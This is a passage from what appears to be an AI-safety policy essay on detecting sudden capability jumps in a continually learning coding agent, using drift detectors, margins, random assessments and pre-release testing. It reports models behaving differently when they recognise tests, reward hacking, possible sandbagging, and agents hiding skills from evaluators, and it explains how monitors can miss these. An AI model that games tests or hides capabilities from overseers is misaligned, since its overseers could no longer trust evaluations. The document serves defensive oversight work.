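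In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in much smaller models and studied when it arises. They found that the direction of the changes fine-tuning made to the model turned sharply within a narrow range of training steps, and they linked this turn to a transition in behaviour. In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that behaviour changed after a peak in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly each batch of examples pushes the weights to change. The peak could in principle serve as an early warning, and engineers routinely record the gradient norm.

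These experiments concern propensity, or what a model tends to do, rather than capability. GPT-4o could already write insecure code and hostile text before anyone fine-tuned it. But the experiments do show that a short round of fine-tuning on ordinary-looking data can change a model's behavior sharply and broadly. A company that fine-tunes weekly might run through several thousand examples between two Friday probes, so it would see the model only before and after the change. A probe that tested only coding would not detect the change at all.

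### New tools, more computation and saved skills

A change to an agent's scaffolding can take effect all at once. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this scaffolding the agent's harness.

Suppose an attack has four stages. The coding agent succeeds at each of the first three 90% of the time but always fails at the fourth, because it cannot inspect a running program. Its chance of completing the attack is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0, or zero. If the company then adds a debugger that raises the agent's success rate at the fourth stage to 90%, its chance of completing the attack rises to 66%, even though it may have had the other three skills for months. A saved note that explains how to do the fourth stage would have the same effect.

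Researchers sometimes express such gains as the increase in training compute that would produce the same improvement, much as Anthropic did with effective compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced this "compute-equivalent gain" in a survey of tools, prompting methods, fine-tuning and similar additions. Most of them improved results on the benchmarks tested by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would, usually at under 1% of the original training cost. A single addition could therefore exceed the fourfold step in effective compute in Anthropic's first policy.

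The survey covers models that are now very old, and its factors apply to particular benchmarks. A newer result concerns computation at the time of use. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the Lyptus study, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours on cyber tasks under the study's standard token limit. When the researchers reran the tasks it had failed, with a limit of 10 million tokens, the horizon rose to 10.5 hours.

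At the study's recent doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress. Under Anthropic's illustrative baseline, in which effective compute grows ninefold per year, ten months corresponds to a roughly sixfold increase. This conversion is crude because it combines trends from different sources. The whole gain came without any training, though it is probably overestimated, because rerunning only the failures gives the model a second chance at tasks it missed by bad luck and keeps every lucky success.

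Agents have also made large gains, mostly on harmless tasks, by saving skills for reuse. In *Voyager* (2023), Wang, Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 play Minecraft and store each working program for later use. The agent obtained 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents and reached some milestones up to 15 times as fast. Without the stored programs, its progress tended to level off in the later stages, when each new item depended on several earlier ones. In *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024), Wang, Mao and colleagues let web-browsing agents save routines from finished tasks, which raised their success rates on two benchmarks by 25% and 51% relative to the same agents without the routines.

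Both studies show that memory can add a lot to a system's capabilities, and *Voyager* also suggests that saved skills build on one another. Neither study was designed to find jumps between closely spaced checks, and neither was Harvey's work with "dreaming".

There seems to be no public series of measurements that tracks a dangerous capability through successive updates of a product that keeps learning. The closest capability data come from AISI's tests of two versions of Mythos Preview, but these give only two points, and both versions were checkpoints that Anthropic supplied for testing. The household-agent study described earlier has more points, but it measures behaviour rather than capability. Frontier results cover dangerous skills directly, but they compare separate models rather than successive updates of one. It is therefore unknown how often a weekly update or a new set of notes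 produces a jump, and one company could not find out quickly from its own experience. If the company with the coding agent had made 50 weekly updates without a jump, it could rule out only rates above about 6% per update, or about three jumps a year, with 95% confidence.

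## When does a jump get past a drift-based trigger?

An operator who does not know how often jumps occur can still work out how large a gain a given trigger would withstand.

### The margin condition

A trigger gives enough warning if

G + A < M

where G is the largest credible gain in capability between two checks, A is the gain while the full assessment runs, and M is the safety margin. In the worst case, one check finds the agent just short of the trigger level. The agent then gains almost G before the next check fires the trigger, and a further A before the assessors report. If stronger safeguards take time to install, the gains in that time count towards A too. Google reasons in a similar way when it sets its alert thresholds.

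The coding agent has a margin of 10 points, and assessing it takes six weeks. If it improves by r points a week and keeps learning throughout, weekly checks are enough only if r + 6r is less than 10, so r must be below about 1.4. Daily checks raise that limit only to about 1.6, because most of the delay comes from the assessment. At 3 points a week, the agent would pass the threshold within four weeks of the alarm, even without a jump. If the company stops the agent from learning during the assessment, only growth between checks counts, so weekly checks are enough for any growth below 10 points a week.

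Suppose the agent is equally likely to be anywhere between 30 and 40 when a jump comes. A 12-point jump takes it past 50 only if it starts above 38, which has a 20% chance. The chance rises to 50% for a 15-point jump and 100% for a jump of more than 20 points. So a jump slightly larger than the margin usually still triggers an alarm in time.

G is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate. The largest gain observed so far is only a lower bound on G, and a year without a jump does not rule out a later one.

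### When the metric moves less than the capability

These calculations assume that a point of score always corresponds to a point of capability. Suppose instead that after the last full assessment, capability rises by s points for every point of score. The agent was then 20 points below the threshold. By the time the score has risen from 30 to 40 and fired the trigger, capability has risen by 10s, which leaves a margin of 20 − 10s. Capability also keeps rising s times as fast as the score while the company responds. If the score rises by half a point a week and the agent keeps learning during the assessment, the longest safe interval between checks, in weeks, is

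(20 − 10s) / (0.5 × s) − 6

| Capability gained per point of score | Margin left when the trigger fires | Longest safe interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 14 weeks |
| 1.25 | 7.5 points | 6 weeks |
| 1.5 | 5 points | Under 5 days |
| 2 | None | None |

If danger rises with general ability 50% more steeply than the company assumed, the safe interval falls from 14 weeks to less than five days. The company could easily make this mistake if the steepness changes. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) raises the possibility that danger follows an S-shaped curve as general ability improves, rising slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. A company that measured the relation on the first, shallow part of the curve would overestimate its margin on the steep part.

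In the extreme case, capability changes while the metric stays still, and no interval is short enough to prevent a missed alarm.

Even a trigger that fires in time helps only if the full assessment then finds the capability. Bova and colleagues model this with a danger scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5, and a detection rate for the tests at each level. They compare two sets of tests, one with four times the detection rate of the other. If danger rises by one level per time step, the better tests detect the crossing 0.5 steps late on average and the poorer ones 1.5 steps late. The poorer tests have just under a 10% chance of never detecting it. That chance rises to 40% if testing becomes sparse above level 6, and it exceeds 80% for both sets if the threshold lies in the sparsely tested range.

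Detection rates of 2 and 0.5 per level reproduce these figures. With the poorer tests, a system 0.2 levels past the threshold has about a 10% chance of being detected, while one that has jumped 2 levels past it has a 63% chance. A larger jump is easier to detect, but the system is also further past the threshold when the tests detect it.

### A detector that adds up small changes

The company's trigger compares a single reading with a fixed level, so it is sensitive to luck. If the engineers draw 100 new programs each week and the agent's true success rate is 30%, the score has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. The score would then reach 40 by chance about once a year.

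A cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, reduces this problem by combining readings. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954, and *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) notes that people use it both in factory quality control and to detect changes affecting machine-learning systems. After each check, it updates a running total S:

S = max(0, S + x − k)

Here x is how far the reading is above its baseline, and k is an allowance subtracted each time. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the allowance pulls S down while nothing has changed, so only a shift larger than k builds up. Raising k or h reduces false alarms but delays detection, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024).

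This example uses k = 0.5 and h = 5, with everything measured in units of noise (one unit is the 4.6 points above). The margin here is the distance from the baseline to the capability threshold, because this detector does not fire at a fixed level. The example sets that margin at 1.5 units and, for now, ignores random fluctuation.

First, suppose capability and the metric both rise by 0.05 per check. S stays at zero for ten checks because x has not yet exceeded k. It then grows by 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and so on, reaching 5.25 at check 24. The level is then 1.2, still below the threshold.

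Next, suppose both rise by 2 at once. S is 1.5, 3, 4.5 and then 6 over the first four checks, so the alarm sounds at the fourth check. But the agent had already passed the threshold by the first.

Finally, suppose capability rises by 2 but the metric rises by only 0.1, which is less than half a point on the probe. Each check then adds 0.1 to S and subtracts 0.5, so S stays at zero.

| Change | Alarm | Level of the metric | Has the agent passed the threshold? |
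|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise of 0.05 per check | Check 24 | 1.2 | No |
| Sudden rise of 2 | Check 4 | 2 | Yes, before check 1 |
| Sudden rise in capability that moves the metric by 0.1 | None | 0.1 | Yes, before check 1 |

The detector catches the sudden rise of 2 six times as fast as the steady one, but still too late. It catches the steady rise with little time to spare. If checks are weekly and the agent keeps learning, the six-week assessment would end at check 30, just as the agent reached the threshold.

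A faster rule would not help in the second case, because the agent would already have passed the threshold before the first check after the sudden rise. If the company instead raised the alarm at any single reading above 1.5, it would catch the rise at that check 69% of the time, but it would also get a false alarm about every 15 checks.

### How long a small shift can stay hidden

With random fluctuation, even the third case would eventually set off an alarm. Bourazas gives an approximation for the average number of checks this takes:

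(eᵇ − b − 1) / (2q²), where q = k − shift and b = 2q(h + 1.166)

For the shift of 2, this gives 3.9 checks, close to the four in the example. For the shift of 0.1, it gives about 415, which is eight years of weekly checks. With no shift, the detector gives a false alarm about every 938 checks, so the company would have little reason to think an alarm after the shift of 0.1 was real.

False alarms may also be more common than this, because the formula assumes errors in successive readings are independent. Bourazas describes a detector designed to give one false alarm every 200 checks. It gave one every 38 when successive readings had a correlation of 0.5. Scores from nearly identical weekly versions of an agent could well be correlated, especially if the engineers reuse the same programs.

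No detector can avoid a long wait for a small shift. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give a lower limit on the average delay, which holds when false alarms are rare:

shortest average delay ≈ ln(γ) / D

Here γ is the average number of checks between false alarms, and D measures how much the readings differ after the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies this limit to language models, interprets D as the average evidence per reading and ln(γ) as the evidence needed to justify an alarm. If the noise follows a bell curve, D is half the square of the shift, so a shift of 0.1 takes about 400 times as long to detect as a shift of 2. If the metric does not change, D is zero and the wait is infinite.

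Xie and colleagues also show a CUSUM detecting a shift of 0.1 after only 60 readings, but this was a single run, and they had tuned the CUSUM to exactly that shift. A detector with their settings would take about 250 readings on average by Bourazas' formula, with a false alarm roughly every 1,000 readings. Tuning helps, but 250 weekly readings would still take almost five years, and the company would have to know in advance how small a shift to look for.

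### Abrupt and gradual drift in practice

Researchers have tested such detectors mainly on concept drift, in which the relationship a model learned from past data stops holding. For example, a model that predicts electricity prices can become less accurate after market rules change.

*Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) compared detectors on artificial data with abrupt or gradual drift. The best one, ADWIN, detected every abrupt drift in the first batch of data that contained it, with no false alarms. It also identified the correct week of the drift in real data from an Australian electricity market that had just opened to trade with other regions. When artificial drift took 10,000 or more samples to complete, detectors that monitored a model's errors still detected it fairly promptly, but in some cases they also flagged every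 batch without drift.

However, detectors did not always catch sudden drift. Two well-known detectors, DDM and EDDM, missed the abrupt drift in every run on all three artificial datasets. ADWIN became much slower when one class of examples was twice as common as the other.

*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) compared ten detectors using 16 datasets. The detectors generally did worse on gradual drift than on sudden drift, because gradual drift never changes performance suddenly. *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020) likewise found that detection delays were longest for the most gradual changes and shortest for sudden, complete ones.

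These results support the first half of the worked example, that detectors react faster to abrupt changes. They do not show whether an alarm comes in time, because the benchmarks measure delay from the start of the drift and include no capability threshold. A detector that scores badly on gradual drift can still sound its alarm within the safety margin. Even a perfect score on abrupt drift in Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues' test means an alarm in the first batch after the change, which may be too late. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) explains that alarms usually lag behind the drift because most detectors need a minimum amount of new data.

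Drift detectors are also designed to detect a model getting worse, and Iovine and colleagues hold that improvements should not set off an alarm. An operator worried about dangerous capabilities needs an alarm when the model improves. Reversing the direction is easy, but choosing what to measure is harder. Iovine and colleagues ran DDM on the same gradually drifting data using the errors of different prediction models. With one model, DDM gave a false alarm about every 238,000 readings and missed 70% of the drifts. With another, it gave one about every 1,400 readings and missed 40%. The choice of metric can therefore matter as much as the choice of detector, even when the metric is performance on the task itself.

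### From delay to exposure

A detector's delay is measured in readings, so its length in days depends on how often the operator takes them. Xie and colleagues point out that 60 readings take two months at one per day, but one second at 60 per second. The important quantity for safety is exposure, the time during which people can use an agent that has passed the threshold but doesn't yet have stronger safeguards.

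Suppose the coding agent's sudden rise of 2 arrives with a Monday update. With weekly probes on Fridays, the probes on days 4, 11 and 18 raise the total, and the one on day 25 sets off the alarm. Daily probes would set it off on Thursday of the same week as the update.

Testing each update before serving it to users hardly reduces the exposure if the company runs only one probe per update. The first probe raises S only to 1.5, so the company serves the update. The alarm sounds three Mondays later, after the skill has been in use for 21 days. To stop the first update, the company would need to take all four readings before release.

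| When the company runs the probe | Exposure before the alarm | Total if the agent stays in use during the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Every Friday | 25 days | 67 days |
| Every day | 3 days | 45 days |
| Once before serving each update | 21 days | 63 days |
| Four times before serving each update | None | None, if the company holds the update back |

The first three totals assume that the company keeps the agent in service, with the new skill, during the six-week assessment. In that case, daily checks shorten exposure by only a third. If the company instead returned to an older version as soon as the alarm sounded, daily checks would shorten exposure from 25 days to 3.

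The last row leaves out random fluctuation, which would make four probes miss a rise of 2 roughly three times in ten. The probes would also need four new sets of programs, because reusing one set would repeat much of the same chance error. They still could not detect a skill the agent acquires from its own notes between updates.

If the trigger misses a jump, exposure can last until the next scheduled assessment is complete. If assessments start every six months and take six weeks, that could be more than seven months.

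### Is a brief late alarm harmless?

Three days of exposure may matter little in ordinary machine learning, where a short delay in detection is often acceptable. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) proves that late detection can even give better overall accuracy than immediate detection. In one of its cases, the data change for a single example and then change back, so a model that adapted at once would be adapting to a change that had already ended. Waiting in that case leads to one wrong prediction.

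Safety-critical fields set a deadline for the alarm instead. *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection* (2017) describes monitoring for satellite navigation, where standards specify a maximum "time to alert". Engineers consider faults shorter than this less dangerous because they have little effect on the system. If a fault lasts longer, they count an alarm after the deadline as a missed detection. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (2021) uses a similar criterion, the probability that the alarm comes within a time T of the change, and lets the user choose T to suit the problem.

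For the coding agent, T should depend on which harms the company or the victims can reverse. The company can restore an earlier version of the agent and close an attacker's account, and victims can replace stolen passwords and repair damaged files from backups. But nobody can make stolen data secret again. An attacker who has installed a hidden way into a network keeps it after losing access to the agent, and a working exploit remains useful until every affected system has a fix.

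If the harm is irreversible, T has to be shorter than the time an attack takes. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours for the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated attack, so an agent with similar abilities could complete several attacks between daily checks.

A shorter exposure still reduces the risk. If each day of exposure carried a 1% chance of an irreversible attack (an invented figure), the total chance would be 3% over 3 days, 22% over 25 days and 49% over 67 days. Daily checks are therefore worth having, even though an attack could still happen before the alarm.

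The harm may also grow faster than the exposure. Xie and colleagues note that in aircraft systems, communication networks and power grids, the effects of an undetected fault can grow exponentially. If attackers used each compromised machine to reach others, and the number of compromised machines doubled every 5 days, it would grow by about half in 3 days but 32-fold in 25.

Some dangerous projects take much longer than a cyberattack. Someone using a model's advice to make a biological weapon might need months of laboratory work, so an alarm after 25 days could come well before anyone was hurt. But even if the model were then withdrawn, that person would still have the advice it had already given.

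## How should triggers be designed if jumps cannot be ruled out?

An operator who cannot put an upper limit on the size of a jump needs some checks that still work when the monitored metric fails. The Frontier Model Forum says many developers may decide in advance to run a fuller assessment after a set rise in scores or a set length of time, however far the model seems to be from a threshold. The Forum's reason is that benchmarks might not capture a jump. It accepts that some of these assessments will prove unnecessary, because missing a dangerous capability is worse than testing too much.

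In METR's template for a safety framework, a hypothetical developer runs light tests at every doubling of effective compute, after every phase of post-training, and before giving the model new tools, opening it to new teams or using it for major internal operations. METR does not recommend the template as it stands, but the template combines triggers based on a metric with triggers based on events, and the two kinds fail in different circumstances.

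### Scores for partial progress and separate skills

The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers have begun giving partial credit on difficult tasks, or splitting them into component skills, hoping for earlier signals. This can help prevent both late and missed alarms. If the coding agent suddenly learns to find one of the 20 kinds of flaw in its probe, the overall score would rise by only 5 points, but a separate score for that kind would rise from 0% to 100%.

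This requires a larger probe. With five programs per kind, an agent that finds 30% of every kind would, by chance, find at least four of the five programs of some kind in 46% of weeks. With 20 programs per kind, the company could set the alarm at 14 out of 20, and it would go off by chance about once in four years. That takes 400 programs a week instead of 100.

Boaz Barak's objection applies here, because nobody may know the component skills of an attack until a model has carried it out. The company can partly address this by adding simulated attacks on whole networks, scored by the stage reached and by whether the attack succeeded. The agent has to find the necessary skills itself. But the simulations still reflect attacks somebody has already imagined.

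### Signals from inside the network

An internal precursor could give warning before behaviour changes, and so earlier than any test score. But Howe's method needs many training runs for calibration, and someone must already have identified the precursor. The company could still watch for simpler skills that attacks depend on, such as tracing how data moves through a program, and use an alarm on those skills to order a quick check instead of a full assessment.

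A monitor that rarely gives false alarms under one training recipe may give no alarms under another. Suppose the tracing signal also rises when the agent gets better at harmless repairs. The engineers notice that in past runs the agent's answers also grew longer whenever it learned to attack, so they set the alarm to require both signs. False alarms almost stop. Then the company starts rewarding short answers, and the agent learns to attack without its answers getting longer, so the alarm doesn't sound. The engineers see nothing wrong, because they expect a good monitor to sound few alarms.

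Each condition added to an alarm removes some false alarms, but a new training recipe may make that condition invalid. This is roughly why Howe's combined monitor failed under altered training, which made networks generalise at weight sizes where ordinary ones never did. If an alarm needs four conditions, and each has a 90% chance of remaining valid after a change of recipe, the chance that all four remain valid is only 66%, assuming they are independent.

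The company should therefore recheck the monitor after every significant change to the recipe. It should also keep a simpler signal running beside the tuned one, even though the simpler signal will give more false alarms.

### Too many alarms

Adding signals soon produces more alarms than a company can investigate properly. Ten independent signals, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm per week, would produce at least one false alarm in nine to ten weeks of the year. If each of those weeks led to a six-week assessment, a single team would have about 57 weeks of work a year from false alarms alone, and staff would start to explain alarms away.

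A quick second check keeps false alarms manageable. If there are about ten false alarms a year, and two days of closer testing on each lets the company dismiss nine of them, only about one leads to a full assessment. The company will sometimes dismiss a real alarm too, so it should keep a record of dismissed alarms and review them after the next full assessment.

Raising the trigger level also reduces the number of alarms. Google's framework allows this when a model has reached an alert threshold but its capabilities are still far from the critical level. This is reasonable if a thorough assessment has just shown that the old level was too cautious. But if staff raise the level after every inconvenient alarm, they will gradually use up the safety margin.

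### Full assessments that ignore the metric

Periodic assessments are common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that nine companies' policies, including those of Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, have provisions on how often to evaluate. A full assessment on a fixed date does little about late alarms, but it limits how long a missed alarm can go unnoticed. It also takes a lot of assessors' time, and because the date is predictable, a team in a hurry could put off a large update until just after the assessment.

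Randomly timed assessments remove most of that predictability, and they also let the operator estimate how often the trigger misses a crossing. Triggered assessments cannot provide that estimate because they happen only after the score has moved, so a crossing that leaves the score flat never leads to one. Similarly, a doctor who gave the definitive test only to patients who had tested positive on a quick one would find the false positives but never learn how many sick patients the quick test had missed.

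The company should therefore run full assessments in randomly chosen quiet weeks, when the trigger did not fire. If every quiet week is equally likely to be chosen, the share of assessed weeks in which the agent is found past the threshold is a fair estimate of the share among all quiet weeks. If the company assesses the agent in 20 such weeks over several years and finds it past the threshold in two, the estimate is 10%. If the assessment detects the capability only 80% of the time, the estimate rises to 12.5%.

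This measures time past the threshold, not the number of misses. Ten per cent of a year could be one miss lasting five weeks or five misses of one week each. To find when a miss began, assessors can test older saved copies of the agent, starting in the middle of the period and halving the remaining span each time. About five tests are enough to find the right update among 26. This works only if the agent kept the skill after gaining it, which is not guaranteed. Howe found that the smallest Pythia model tested partly lost its induction heads late in training.

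Estimates from random assessments improve slowly. If four assessments in a year find nothing, the true share could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. After twelve clean results in three years, it could still be 22%. Companies could pool their results, although their agents and triggers differ. Only random assessments provide evidence of whether the absence of a sign of change is reliable, although spending six weeks on an agent that shows no sign may seem wasteful. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) asks developers to consider the historical accuracy of similar assessments when they set a safety margin. Random assessments would give developers a record of how accurate their triggers have been.

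Starting an assessment in one random week of each quarter is a sensible compromise. If assessments start on a fixed date every 13 weeks, the next one begins an average of 6.5 weeks after a missed jump, and at most 13 weeks after. With a random week in each quarter, the average is about 7.6 weeks and the maximum is 25, which is within the six months that the Code allows between updated reports.

Each of Anthropic's Risk Reports must also consider whether earlier decisions to use certain models internally between reports still appear reasonable in light of later information. This could expose a late or missed alarm, but only if the capability has since become known.

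### Assessment before a planned change

A developer that plans to give an agent a debugger can prevent late and missed alarms from that change by assessing the agent with the debugger before any user gets that version. The same applies to a higher limit on computation, a new base model or access to a new internal system. Assessing first delays the new feature.

Such a rule needs a list of changes that trigger reassessment, and a narrow list will leave out something important. Benchmark scores are a poor guide to what belongs on the list. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model with a new kind of ability, such as using a computer, may need separate assessment even if it does worse than other models on ordinary benchmarks. A broad list would cover more but could halt ordinary work. To avoid this, METR's template starts with light tests and reserves the full process for material changes.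 But no such list covers improvements that come from the agent's own notes.

### Testing updates before users get them

A company that already tests each update for regressions, as Jackson and colleagues do at Cursor, could add an upper limit to its tests and hold back any update that had become much better at a dangerous skill. If the agent crossed the threshold in a single update, the company would then find out before releasing the update to users rather than after. The tests would still miss any dangerous skill they do not cover.

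The company should compare each update with the last fully assessed version. If it compared each update only with the previous version and allowed gains of up to 3 points, ten updates could add 30 points without the company holding any of them back.

Even an operator that releases a new version every five hours has time for these tests. They require more computation than waiting, because 400 small programs can run at the same time and only suspicious updates have to be held back. A more serious problem is that the agent may behave differently when tested. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor confirms that the company's model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and acts differently when it does. Building tests from real sessions and running them in the software that customers use makes the difference harder to detect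 but does not remove it. The Frontier Model Forum also suggests investigating unexpectedly low scores, which may mean that the test is broken or that the model is deliberately underperforming.

Rollback is the backup if a dangerous update reaches users. It has to restore the agent's notes as well as its weights, because the previous weights might perform just as well with the new notes. The company also has to control notes the agent writes during the week. It can keep these in a separate store and release them with the next tested update, although this can delay the benefit of the agent's lessons by up to a week. The Frontier Model Forum points out that changing a deployment quickly helps mainly with risks that escalate continuously, and much less with sudden, severe harm.

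### When training distorts the score

A metric also loses its value if training rewards the agent for changing the score without changing the ability. Cursor had this problem with its reward signals. Its engineers originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid a penalty. Later, the model avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and the share of sessions with edits fell. Jackson and colleagues found the second problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

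The company with the coding agent could distort its own probe by accident. Records of the Friday tests might end up in Monday's training data. Or the engineers might prepare five candidate updates and release the one with the lowest probe score, because a high score would require a six-week assessment. Even if all five were equally capable, the lowest of five scores would be about 5 points too low on average, which is half the rise needed to fire the trigger.

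To prevent this, the company can choose the update first and then score it on new programs that nobody used in training or selection. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* bars developers from training on the inputs or outputs of independent evaluators' tests without permission. A company could apply the same rule to its own probes. Some leakage is likely over the years, which is another reason to have outsiders write part of each assessment.

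### Wider margins and early safeguards

Setting the trigger at 35 instead of 40 widens the margin from 10 points to 15, which protects against larger jumps and against mistakes about how the score relates to danger. If capability rises by two points for every point of score, a trigger at 40 leaves no margin, while one at 35 leaves 10 points. But a wider margin does not prevent a missed alarm if the score stays flat.

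The wider margin requires more testing. With 100 programs, an agent whose true score is still 30 would reach 35 by chance in about one week in six. With 400, this would happen about once a year, about as often as with the old probe and trigger. Genuine growth would also set off the trigger more often, so an agent gaining half a point a week would need a full assessment every 10 weeks instead of every 20. Because nobody knows how large a jump could be, the company cannot be sure that a 15-point margin is enough.

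Safeguards installed before the threshold avoid much of this uncertainty because they are in place whether or not an alarm sounds, which limits the harm from late or missed alarms. The Frontier Model Forum says that some developers may choose safeguards strong enough for the whole range of capabilities a model might have, then continue the detailed assessment during a limited release. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a related rule that allowed deployment if a model was far enough below the threshold or if the stronger safeguards were already in place. When Google considers it appropriate, it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

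For the coding agent, early safeguards could include filters on requests for attacks, limits on automated use, and identity checks for customers who need help with advanced security work. These safeguards would burden legitimate users. If 3% of sessions involved security and the filters wrongly blocked 5% of those, they would wrongly block only 1.5 sessions in 1,000 overall, but the people affected would include those trying to fix security flaws. Identity checks can let most of them through. The trigger would still be needed, because filters designed for one level of skill may fail against a more capable agent.

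### Capabilities nobody thought to test

No trigger can track a skill that nobody has thought of. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* therefore calls for open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties. Its examples of monitoring after release include rewarding people who report flaws and checking public forums and known malware for patterns of use. It also requires developers to give outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions of a model, including those with the fewest safety measures, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already judged safe.

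A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model can justify updating the report on a developer's own model. This trigger is useful because the warning comes from outside the company's list of tests. If another company's agent started tricking employees into revealing passwords, the company with the coding agent could test for that skill the same week. But monitoring for harm usually works only after someone has used the capability, so it tends to detect a jump that other triggers missed very late.

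| Option | Late alarms | Missed alarms | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit and separate skill scores | Helps | Helps with skills the tests cover | More test tasks | The component skills may be unknown |
| Internal precursors | Helps | Helps where the mechanism is known | Calibration runs | A new training recipe can disable the alarm |
| Full assessments on fixed dates | Little effect | Limits how long they last | Assessors' time | Predictable, with long gaps |
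| Full assessments at random | Little effect | Limits how long they last and estimates how common they are | Assessors' time | Estimates improve slowly |
| Assessment before a planned change | Helps | Helps | Delays to new features | Does not cover unplanned changes |
| Testing before release, with rollback | Helps a great deal | Helps only with skills the tests cover | Computation and held updates | The agent may act differently in tests |
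| Wider margin | Helps | No effect if the score is flat | Larger probes, more assessments | The largest possible jump is unknown |
| Safeguards before the threshold | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Obstacles for legitimate users | May fail against a more capable agent |

### A schedule for the coding agent

The company could combine these options as follows:

- At all times, filters and identity checks restrict attack-related work. The agent's new notes stay in a separate store.
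- Every Friday, engineers freeze the next update, including the week's notes. They run 400 new programs, scored by kind of flaw, and several simulated attacks on whole networks.
- Every Monday, they release the update if its average is below 35, no kind of flaw has risen by 40 points since the last full assessment, and no simulated attack has succeeded for the first time. An average of 35 or more leads directly to a full assessment. Any other warning, including an unexplained fall in scores, leads first to a two-day check. The old version stays in service meanwhile.
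- Before adding a tool, raising the computation limit or changing the base model, they assess the agent with the change in place.
- In one random week each quarter, they start a full assessment of a frozen copy, whatever the scores. Outside experts spend part of it on open-ended testing.
- After any significant change to the fine-tuning recipe, they recheck the alarm levels.

An update that takes the agent from 34 to 51 would fail Friday's tests and never reach users. If the agent learned the last of four skills needed for an attack, the average might rise by only 5 points, but the score for that kind of flaw would reveal the change. Friday's tests would also cover improvements from notes, and comparison with the last full assessment would catch slow growth. The debugger would be assessed separately before release.

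The ability to chain several minor flaws into one attack is harder to catch, because the small programs do not test it. The simulated attacks would reveal it if one of them required it. Otherwise, the company would depend on the random assessments, which would produce a result after about 14 weeks on average and 31 at worst. Until then, early safeguards would be the main protection.

The schedule of four random assessments a year, plus about five triggered by growth of half a point a week, would take 54 weeks of work, which is too much for one team. The actual total would be somewhat lower because a random assessment also resets the baseline. The Code lets developers reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate, and the Frontier Model Forum estimates that targeted tests of key dangerous skills take from a few days to a couple of weeks. At two weeks each, nine assessments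 would take 18 weeks. If the company still could not keep up, it could update the agent every two weeks instead of every week.

Some dangers would get past every layer. An agent that hid a skill whenever it was tested would pass both the weekly tests and the full assessments. So would an agent with a skill that neither the company nor the outside experts had thought to look for. The schedule also covers only what the company releases. If a customer gave the agent a private tool and a long series of hints, it might, within a single session, carry out an attack that it could not have completed on Friday. This would happen without any update, and the agent might keep no record of how it had succeeded.
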